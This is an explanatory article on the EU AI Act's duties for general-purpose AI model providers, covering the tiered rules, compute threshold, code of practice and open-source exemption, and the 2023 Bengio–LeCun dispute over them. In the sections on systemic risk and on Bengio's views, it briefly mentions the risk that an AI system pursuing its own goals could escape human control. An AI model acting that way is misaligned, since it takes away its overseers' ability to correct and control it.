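# The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the dispute between Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun

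## What are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and where do Bengio and LeCun stand on them?

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose research helped make such models possible, disagreed about these rules. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton. In late 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the law, The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* reported that LeCun disagreed with the other two laureates. Bengio wanted binding duties on developers, while LeCun had signed an op-ed warning that over-regulation would kill innovation. The final law included the duties. Bengio later helped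 write the code of practice that spells them out, and Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, refused to sign it.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 mainly as a way to sort uses of AI by the harm they could do. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. Others are "high-risk" and carry heavy duties. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives as examples software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Because the duties depend on purpose, a ranking program can be almost free of them when it ranks films and high-risk when it ranks job applicants.

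A large language model fits this scheme badly because it has no single purpose when its developer releases it. One company can build a CV sorter on it and another a homework tutor. Article 3 of the Act therefore defines a general-purpose AI model by its breadth. The model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many "downstream" systems, meaning products that other companies build on it. In the 2023 negotiations, people mostly used "foundation model" for roughly the same thing. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which matters for LeCun's complaints about the regulation of research.

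"Significant generality" can't be measured directly, so the Commission's guidelines offer a rule of thumb, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and 10^23 of them is typical for training a model with a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model above this threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

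The duties fall on the "provider", the company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based, even if it gives the model away. In the European Commission's reading, developers who take a free model and train it further become providers themselves only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, they have to document only their own changes.

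If a start-up builds a CV sorter on another company's model, the start-up is responsible for the sorter and the other company for the model. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, so they are now enforceable well before the high-risk rules, even though they were added to the Act later.

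### Two tiers of duties

In 2023, negotiators called the design of the EU's rules a "tiered approach", with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Article 53 sets out the four light duties that apply to every provider.

The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that want to build on the model enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which must include detecting and respecting notices from rights holders who opt their works out of data mining. It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that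 supervises these models. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The copyright policy can limit what data a company collects. The other duties require companies to record information and share it, though only the training summary must be made public. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and it exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties if they meet certain conditions and the model carries no systemic risk.

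Models that pose a "systemic risk" fall under the stricter tier of rules. Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. In August 2026 the Commission gave a more concrete list in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

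For models in this class Article 55 adds four duties to those of Article 53:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
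- protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The duty to mitigate risks is the one that goes beyond paperwork, because a provider in the upper tier may have to change its model or hold it back. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, pointed to this gap in its *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), writing that developers could not be sure they were complying and regulators could not be sure developers were doing enough.

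### What 10^25 FLOP measures

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish for each new model, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, unless its provider shows otherwise.

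A chip that performs a thousand trillion (10^15) operations a second would take over 300 years to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips, running without breaks or waste, would take about twelve days. The threshold is a hundred times the guideline figure for counting as a general-purpose model.

The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a loose guide to the model's ability. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and a company can estimate the figure before training ends, when no finished model exists to test. But better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. In Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the drafters call the threshold an initial one and expect the EU to adjust it for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

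Two procedures correct for errors in the meantime. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The European Commission lists test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

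Neither procedure removes the mismatch between the capability test, which moves with the frontier, and the 10^25 threshold, which stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* for the news service MLex, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary", which gives it considerable discretion over when to act. If the threshold does not change, the stricter rules will cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier.

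### The AI Office and the code of practice

In law, "the AI Office" means the Commission, so the Office's decisions are the Commission's. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company that turns over €100 billion a year could be fined up to €3 billion.

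During the year before that date, the duties already applied but the Commission could not punish a breach. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the providers, and it still uses these first. But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information as early as 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

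A code of practice fills in the details. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and helps organise the writing of such codes. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, with support from civil society, academics and other experts, and it must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and appeared on 10 July. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

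Under Article 53 of the Act, providers "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical norm. Only such a standard brings a legal presumption of conformity. Accounts of the code often overstate the legal effect of signing it. The Center for AI Safety, for example, told its readers that regulators will assume a provider who follows the code also complies with the Act. A company that neither follows an approved code nor meets a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta lawfully chose this option, but the duties still apply to companies that refuse to sign.

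The dates from August 2024 onwards come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for older models, the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament, Council and Commission reach a political deal, including the rules for general-purpose models |
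| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The code of practice appears |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

### The two scientists

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, the city's AI research institute. He and LeCun worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s and wrote papers together for years afterwards. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Bengio said publicly that he had changed his mind about how soon machines might match human intelligence, and that it could be a matter of years. He mainly fears that people could use very capable systems to do great damage, for instance with biological weapons, and that a system that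 pursues goals of its own could escape human control. Because nobody can rule these out at present, he thinks developers should have to show that their models are safe. He backed binding rules in 2023 as an academic. Soon afterwards he became chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for some thirty governments, and from autumn 2024 he chaired the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing systemic risk. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to be safe.

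LeCun is a professor at New York University, best known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which enabled computers to recognise images. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to set up its AI research laboratory, and was its chief AI scientist both when he signed the 2023 op-ed and when Meta turned down the code in July 2025. He left at the end of that year, before enforcement began, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He holds that language models lack a grasp of the physical world and cannot plan as people do, that human-level AI will need a different design, and that an intelligent machine will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds one in. On that view, rules against loss of control address a danger from machines that do not exist yet. He worries more that a few companies will end up controlling AI, and sees freely available models as the remedy. Meta had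 an interest in the same conclusion while he worked there, since it was releasing the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, but that does not determine whether his argument is right. LeCun accepts regulation of applications but opposes regulation of research and development. His position is therefore compatible with the Act's rules on uses such as CV sorting, but with very little of its chapter on models.

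## How did Bengio and LeCun oppose each other while the law was negotiated in 2023?

Bengio and LeCun tried to influence the negotiations from outside, each signing texts that other people had organised and aimed at the politicians who would decide. LeCun signed an industry letter against the European Parliament's draft on 30 June 2023. Bengio signed an article in *Le Monde* and two open letters in late November, when France, Germany and Italy were trying to remove binding duties on models from the law. The draft changed a good deal between June and November, so they were partly arguing about different versions.

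### How duties on models entered the draft

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no duties for models. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council (the member states' side of the negotiations), added the first article on general-purpose AI to the text. The article would exclude general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application, according to the think tank Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

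France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed this. Its compromise text of 13 May, the Council of the European Union's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), replaced the Slovenian article with three new ones. Under these, a general-purpose system that might be used as high-risk AI had to meet some of the high-risk rules, including those on risk management, data and technical documentation. This applied even if the provider released only a pre-trained model and left customers to fine-tune it, that is, train it further for a particular task. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. So was a provider of any size that in good faith excluded high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse.

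The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept the idea that some rules for high-risk systems should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, as the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory noted in *Byte by byte* (2023). ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

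In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to treat any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would catch many harmless activities. The Parliament then settled on a separate category, foundation models, with duties set out in a new Article 28b. It approved its draft on 14 June. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would have to document the model for the companies building on it and have independent experts test it. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

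The Council's text gave providers duties because someone might use their systems for a high-risk purpose. The Parliament instead based the duties on the kind of model a provider had built, regardless of how anyone used it, and most of the dispute that followed was about this change.

### The industry letter of 30 June

Two weeks after the vote, Cédric O, René Obermann and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), subtitled "Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde". O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and now advised Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring. Obermann chaired Airbus, and zu Fürstenberg was a partner in a venture fund. LeCun was one of about 150 people who signed, along with the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom and Mistral's founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample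 and Timothée Lacroix.

The signatories compared generative AI with the invention of the internet and expected countries with the best language models to gain a decisive advantage. They wrote that the Parliament's draft would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases", and that the resulting costs and liability would drive companies and capital out of Europe, but they gave no figure for the costs. They thought nobody yet knew much about the real risks or applications, so they wanted the law to state broad principles and an EU body of experts to work out the details and keep adapting them. O made the same objection to Mukherjee (2023), a reporter for Reuters, saying that the Parliament had moved from a risk-based approach to a "technology-based" one.

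The signatories still wanted some rules. They wrote that a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety testing before the release of new models were "requirements that must be enforced". Tudorache told Mukherjee that they could not have read the draft carefully, because their suggestions were already in it. He was largely right, since the Parliament's draft required tests before release and provided for an AI Office. The main difference was that the Parliament wrote the duties into the law itself, while the signatories wanted the expert body to write them in dialogue with industry. Signing did not necessarily mean opposing rules on models. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker signed, although he had proposed duties for foundation models.

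The op-ed that The Innovator credited to O and LeCun had more than 150 signatories and ran in *Les Echos*, the *Financial Times*, *Handelsblatt* and other outlets. It was most likely the June letter, because the argument and the number of signatories match.

The letter warned about European competitiveness, but LeCun's own statements that autumn emphasized the power of the big technology companies. He argued that regulating AI research and development would strengthen them under the guise of safety, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture", rules that suit the firms they are supposed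 to restrain. The Decoder also reported a post in which he wrote that calls to regulate research implied that researchers were incompetent, reckless or evil.

His distinction between research and products differs from the letter's distinction between models and applications. A model that a company releases for others to build on is no longer only research, even if nobody has yet turned it into an application. In November the Parliament's negotiators offered the exclusion for research and prototyping that is now in the Act. This addressed the objection about research but not the one about models.

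### Tiers, and the breakdown in November

The idea of sorting models into tiers came in part from developers who could not have met the June duties. In July Open Future published a position paper with Creative Commons, the code-hosting company GitHub, the AI company Hugging Face and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION. According to EleutherAI, they asked for "proportional requirements" for foundation models that took account of open-source development. Open Future later explained the reasoning in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). It argued that basic transparency would be easy for independent open-source developers because they already document their work, but that they lack the staff and money for heavier duties. Those duties, it said, should fall on models that well-resourced organisations deploy at scale.

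By October the Council was considering a version of this, with a top tier for "very capable foundation models" whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. Independent auditors would regularly check the providers of these models. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, included the tiers in its compromise proposal.

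Microsoft wrote to member states on 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable models, whereas Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier. Google compared the tier to regulating the details of a car's production when one could run crash tests. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for the digital industry, objected in a joint letter published on 23 November that "very capable" or "high-impact" models could not be measured and that the concept would soon be out of date.

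The talks broke down in November, when representatives of France and Germany asked the other negotiators to withdraw the rules for foundation models and the Parliament's team ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, an association for privacy specialists, that if asked that day he would have put the chance of passing the Act at "maybe 0% or 10%".

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They held that the risks lie in the application of AI and that the law should regulate applications. They rejected "un-tested norms" and any two-tier system for foundation models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card stating such facts as the number of parameters, the intended uses and limits,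 and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could draw up guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report one another's breaches to it. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, the EU could create penalties after an impact assessment.

The three governments accepted that every developer must publish information about its model, so their proposal for "mandatory self-regulation" had more substance than Open Future suggested by calling the phrase an oxymoron. But they left out any duty to reduce risks and any prompt penalty for a company that published a poor model card or none. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that Voss said the Parliament could not accept the paper. Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation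 would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which the Parliament was already asking for.

### Bengio's argument and the replies to it

Fourteen specialists signed the article in *Le Monde* on 27 November, including Bengio, the French roboticist Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) warned that giving up an ambitious legal framework would weaken Europe's historic standing as a regulator. Bengio also signed two open letters that week, with Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. One called on policymakers to adopt the tiered approach. The other went to the German government on 28 November, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. Gary Marcus, a cognitive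 scientist and entrepreneur who signed both, printed long extracts in his newsletter. In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Marcus wrote that the remaining obstacle was the burden on smaller companies, and that the tiered approach removed it.

By then Bengio was best known to the public for warning about AI beyond human control. The texts he signed for the EU dealt mostly with more immediate issues: disinformation, fraud, cybersecurity accidents, and who pays when a product built on a faulty model fails. This focus made the texts easier to accept for a government worried about its industry, and it keeps their argument from depending on his view of how soon machines will match people.

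Only the company that trains a foundation model has access to its training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weak points. A start-up that builds a CV sorter on the model can test the sorter but cannot see the data the model was trained on. The signatories of the letter to Germany concluded that severe risks the provider does not deal with "won't be mitigated at all".

Mensch had given the best-known answer to this on 16 November. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage", he wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2023). He argued that although people can write malware in the programming language C, states do not regulate C; they ban the malware and strengthen networks. He saw language models as only a more abstract way of programming computers, and thought nothing in their behaviour justified different treatment.

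The comparison with C holds in that harm depends on use and the maker of a general tool cannot foresee every use. It fails on the point that mattered to Bengio's side, which was how well people understand the technology. C has a published specification, and a C program carries out the instructions its programmer wrote. A foundation model's behaviour comes from training on data that outsiders usually cannot inspect, and Bengio and his co-signatories pointed out that even its designers do not understand precisely how it works. A criminal also has to know how to write malware in C, whereas a capable model may supply some of that knowledge.

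Still, "won't be mitigated at all" is an overstatement. A downstream company can filter the model's inputs and outputs or have a person check the results, and if it holds the weights, it can train the model further. But it cannot discover information that the provider withholds. The argument from knowledge therefore supports a duty to inform more strongly than a duty to reduce risks, and France, Germany and Italy had already accepted a version of the duty to inform.

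Thousands of products may run on one model, which the signatories described as a "single point of failure" for all of them. The provider can fix a flaw in the model itself, while each customer would have to work around it, usually without being able to remove it. In *Le Monde*, Bengio and his co-signatories applied this argument to European industry, saying that makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices would build on models from elsewhere and would alone be responsible for faults they had not caused and could not fix.

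Google's remark about crash tests is partly fair. A flaw that ruins a medical tool may be harmless in a film recommender, so somebody has to test the finished product whatever the model's provider has done. But the top tier consisted largely of tests on the model by outside auditors, which resemble a crash test more than an inspection of the production line. DIGITALEUROPE proposed letting companies divide responsibilities among themselves. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) replied that model providers often have the stronger bargaining position and can shape the contracts. Smaller firms seem to have expected this too, since their association, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, wanted binding duties on model providers.

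O had written that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Bengio and the other signatories answered that the regulation would cover "fewer than 20 regulated entities in the world", each with more than $100 million in capital, while thousands of European companies would use their models. That answer was sound for the tiered version they were defending, but not for the June draft that O and LeCun had attacked, which covered all foundation models. Much of the apparent disagreement over small companies came from the two sides discussing different texts.

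DIGITALEUROPE's complaint about measurement was harder to answer. Bengio admitted in an email to Marcus that the criterion for the top tier was imperfect and would need refining over time, but he thought some criterion was far better than leaving foundation models out. He was probably right about that choice in late November, when the whole Act was at risk. But a fixed criterion covers more models as computation gets cheaper, which is now the problem with the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The figure of fewer than 20 described the market in 2023, and the signatories could not guarantee that it would last.

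The last step in the argument was that voluntary codes would not suffice. A single unsafe model could endanger the public, so people would still be at risk if most companies kept an agreement and one broke it. Researchers at Stanford had also compared the practice of leading providers with the Parliament's draft and found that, without a legal duty to do so, they rarely disclosed adequate information about data, computation and deployment. This is some evidence against relying on model cards without sanctions to enforce them, though it doesn't show that the models were unsafe.

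France, Germany and Italy had a serious reason for waiting, since nobody knew in 2023 which tests and safeguards worked, and a law takes years to amend. The signatories of the June letter had called it bureaucratic and ineffective to write rules for generative AI into law and apply them with a "rigid compliance logic". Yet they and Bengio's side started from nearly the same observation. The industry signatories wrote that "we know very little about the real risks", and the later letter described the risks of foundation models as "not yet fully understood". They disagreed about whether, in the meantime, developers should pay for precautions that might turn out to be needless or the public should be exposed to harms that someone might have caught. No evidence available in 2023 could settle this. The answer depends on how bad one thinks the worst outcomes could be, and Bengio and LeCun differed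 most on that question.

Bengio and his co-signatories also predicted in *Le Monde* that complying with the Act would work as a label of trust and give Europe's new model makers a competitive advantage. Cédric O predicted on LinkedIn that regulating foundation models could be the "final nail in the coffin" for Europe's technological sovereignty. Neither side offered evidence, and the predictions could not be tested until the Act was enforced.

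### What would the duties cost?

The June signatories had spoken of disproportionate costs without specifying any. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published a compromise text for the Act that included an attempt to estimate them. The text proposed two tiers. Every commercial provider would register its model in a public EU database and publish a transparency report. Providers of models with a large demonstrated impact on society would also test their models adversarially, allow outside audits, protect the model weights and report harmful incidents. The upper tier would be defined by impact, for instance by the number of users or of applications built on the model, and the AI Office would set the exact threshold.

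They estimated how much work each item in the transparency report would add to what developers already do for themselves or their clients. They rated thirteen of the sixteen items "minimal cost". These included the computation used, the model's size and its test results, which a developer needs anyway to price its service and win customers. The three items they rated "some cost" were the sources of the data, a summary of the data, and the known risks with the measures against them. They expected that disclosing data sources might need legal review, because it could expose a company to lawsuits.

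The estimate is rough, as its authors admitted. They left out legal fees, which may be the larger part of the cost for a small company, and noted that much would depend on how regulators interpreted the duties. They are also not quite neutral, since one of them, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, had signed the open letters with Bengio. But they set out their reasoning line by line and invited companies to say which items were onerous, which is more than the June signatories had done.

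The costing is weakest for the duties that were most in dispute. It gives no confident estimate for the upper tier, only a guess that compliance would be cheap relative to building and running such a model. This is plausible for a company that spends $100 million on training. But the guess covers only money, and a duty to reduce risks can also take up a company's time, or oblige it to hold back a feature or a whole model.

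### Interests on both sides

LeCun worked for Meta, which expected to fall into the top tier. Meta had sent member states a 134-page table that set the three institutions' drafts beside its own suggestions. Cédric O held shares in Mistral and had changed his mind about regulation. In 2022, as secretary of state, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a framework different from the American one. The German start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers it demanded rules for applications and none for models, which became the German government's position. These details come from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence and selects its facts to support that aim.

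Supporters of the rules had interests at stake too. Meyer noted that Europe's creative sector wanted rules on foundation models largely because it wanted to know whose works were in the training data. The smaller firms that supported the duties stood to shift costs onto their suppliers. Bengio's co-author Miailhe had founded a think tank that produced estimates for the debate. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI reported by senior Commission officials in the first part of the year, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. An academic like Bengio had to make his case mostly in newspapers and open letters.

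LeCun charged that the heads of rival laboratories wanted regulation in order to capture it, but in Brussels their companies mostly pushed the other way. OpenAI had argued for regulating applications, and Altman threatened in May 2023 to leave the EU if compliance proved too hard, then later withdrew the threat. Google wanted to remove the top tier. These companies were closer to LeCun than to Bengio on the rules that the EU was negotiating, whatever they were asking for in Washington or London. Their lobbying has no bearing on whether a language model is like the C language or whether providers know things that their customers cannot.

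### The December deal

The final trilogue began on 6 December. The European Commission had already drafted its *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which dropped the term "foundation model" and exempted open-source models from some of the duties. By early 7 December, the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose AI, as IAPP reported, and the hardest remaining dispute was over police use of AI. They reached the overall deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, after some 36 hours of talks.

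Bengio's side got what it had asked for in principle, since the final Act imposed binding duties on models, in two tiers. But these duties were much weaker than those in the Parliament's June draft. The Act no longer required independent expert tests or broad checks on fundamental rights for every foundation model. Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, that met the computing threshold for the upper tier at the time, and regarded the result as a victory for industry. The start-ups that had lobbied hardest were content. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us".

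A few days after the deal, LeCun posted a criticism that described the rules on foundation models as "added late in the text". Marcus, in *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, called this claim a flagrant lie, saying that the first mention came from the French government in mid-May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.

The documents support Marcus on the date. The French presidency's text of 13 May 2022 sets duties for general-purpose AI systems. It does not use the term "foundation model", but its duties cover systems released as pre-trained models. Open Future described the change the same day in *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The earlier Slovenian text had mentioned general-purpose AI, but only to exclude it. By the time of the deal, negotiators had been discussing duties for general-purpose AI for about nineteen of the thirty-two months since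 the Commission's proposal.

LeCun's phrase is more accurate for some parts of the rules than for others. The duties of May 2022 still depended on possible high-risk use, and the Parliament's draft added duties that applied whatever the use in the first half of 2023. The upper tier entered the negotiations only that autumn, so it is reasonable to call that part late. The phrase is wrong as a description of the regulation of foundation models as a whole, and LeCun had good reason to know it, because he had signed a letter against those rules in June, more than five months before the deal. But "lie" is a claim about his intentions, and "late" is vague enough that he may have been measuring from the 2021 proposal, as O had done when he told Reuters that the approach "was not in the initial text".

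## What did the law exempt for open-source models?

The Washington Post reported that the December 2023 deal gave "broad exemptions" to open-source models, which could benefit Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Meta. LeCun, who disliked other parts of the deal, celebrated the news. The exemption covers most models that developers give away under a free licence, but it lifts only three duties and no longer applies once a model carries systemic risk. Under the Commission's later interpretation of the conditions, Meta's Llama models do not qualify.

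### What the exemption lifts

Article 53(2) exempts a provider from the first two of the four light duties, which are to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on the model. According to the European Commission, the documentation covers the model's architecture, its training and testing, the data, and the computation and energy used. The information for companies, which the provider would otherwise have to supply without being asked, describes the model's intended tasks, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data.

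Article 54(6) exempts providers of open-source models outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it. According to the text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative must check that the provider has met its obligations, keep the documentation for ten years and answer to the AI Office. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the Office why. Few firms would do this for free, so the exemption probably matters most to volunteer groups and small laboratories outside the EU.

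A provider gets both kinds of relief if its model meets three conditions. The licence must be free and open-source and allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the architecture and how to use the model. The model must not carry systemic risk.

Recital 102 gives two reasons for the exemption. Openly shared software and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public is already highly transparent. The second reason explains why the exemption covers only transparency duties. As Recital 104 notes, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright, so providers of open-source models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the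 training content. They must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

Under Recital 104, being transparent and using an open licence does not exempt a provider from the duties for models with systemic risk. The exemption therefore doesn't cover the models that worried Bengio most. This makes sense, since a model that could help someone carry out a biological attack is no less dangerous because anyone can download it.

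| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, for non-EU providers | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
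| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Does not arise | Applies |

### From the Parliament's draft to the final text

Open-source developers began asking for different treatment while the Parliament was still writing its position. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, argued that uniform rules for all foundation models would entrench a few large companies with closed models. LeCun was making much the same argument. The letter's supporters included Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, and Irina Rish, a professor at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded. LAION asked the Parliament to scale the rules to the risk, to exempt open models "where appropriate" from rules meant for closed services such as ChatGPT, and to build public supercomputers for research. It defined an open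 model as one whose developer had published the training data and training code as well as the weights, which is more than the final law requires.

The Parliament's draft of June 2023 exempted open-source AI components in Article 2(5e), but the last sentence of that provision excluded foundation models, so an open model had to meet the same requirements under Article 28b as a closed one. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, which EleutherAI and five other organisations published in July, explained why volunteers could not comply. The biggest obstacle was a quality management system, which needs a finished product to measure quality against and staff who know the law. Independent auditors cost money. Groups that borrow computing time cannot measure the energy they use, because only the owner of the machines can. A loose collaboration may also have nobody who can promise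 to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself had been a volunteer group with no legal form for nearly three years.

The six organisations did not ask the negotiators to exempt open models from documentation. Even the lower of their two proposed tiers would have set basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market.

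The negotiators adopted something close to those tiers in December and added an exemption. Open Future, one of the six, published the leaked clause in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). It said "This Regulation shall not apply to" open-source models, except for the copyright policy, the training summary and the duties for systemic risk. The final law instead applies the whole Act to them and lifts two named duties in Article 53(2). The practical difference is small, but the leaked wording would have removed any duty that the drafters forgot to list, while the final wording keeps it. The final clause also specifies what the licence must allow, which the leaked one had left to the phrase "free and open-source".

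The press accounts were less exact. Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo (2023), in *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, reported for Reuters that the Act would not apply to open-source releases unless, for example, they were high-risk or served purposes the law already banned. Those limits match another clause of the leaked text, now Article 2(12), which covers AI systems (finished products), not the models inside them. The Reuters story omitted that open models still needed a copyright policy and a training summary, and that the most powerful ones kept every duty in the law. Euractiv's account of the same document did list these duties, as Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) recorded on the same day. The Washington Post passage that LeCun welcomed named the likely winners but none of the limits.

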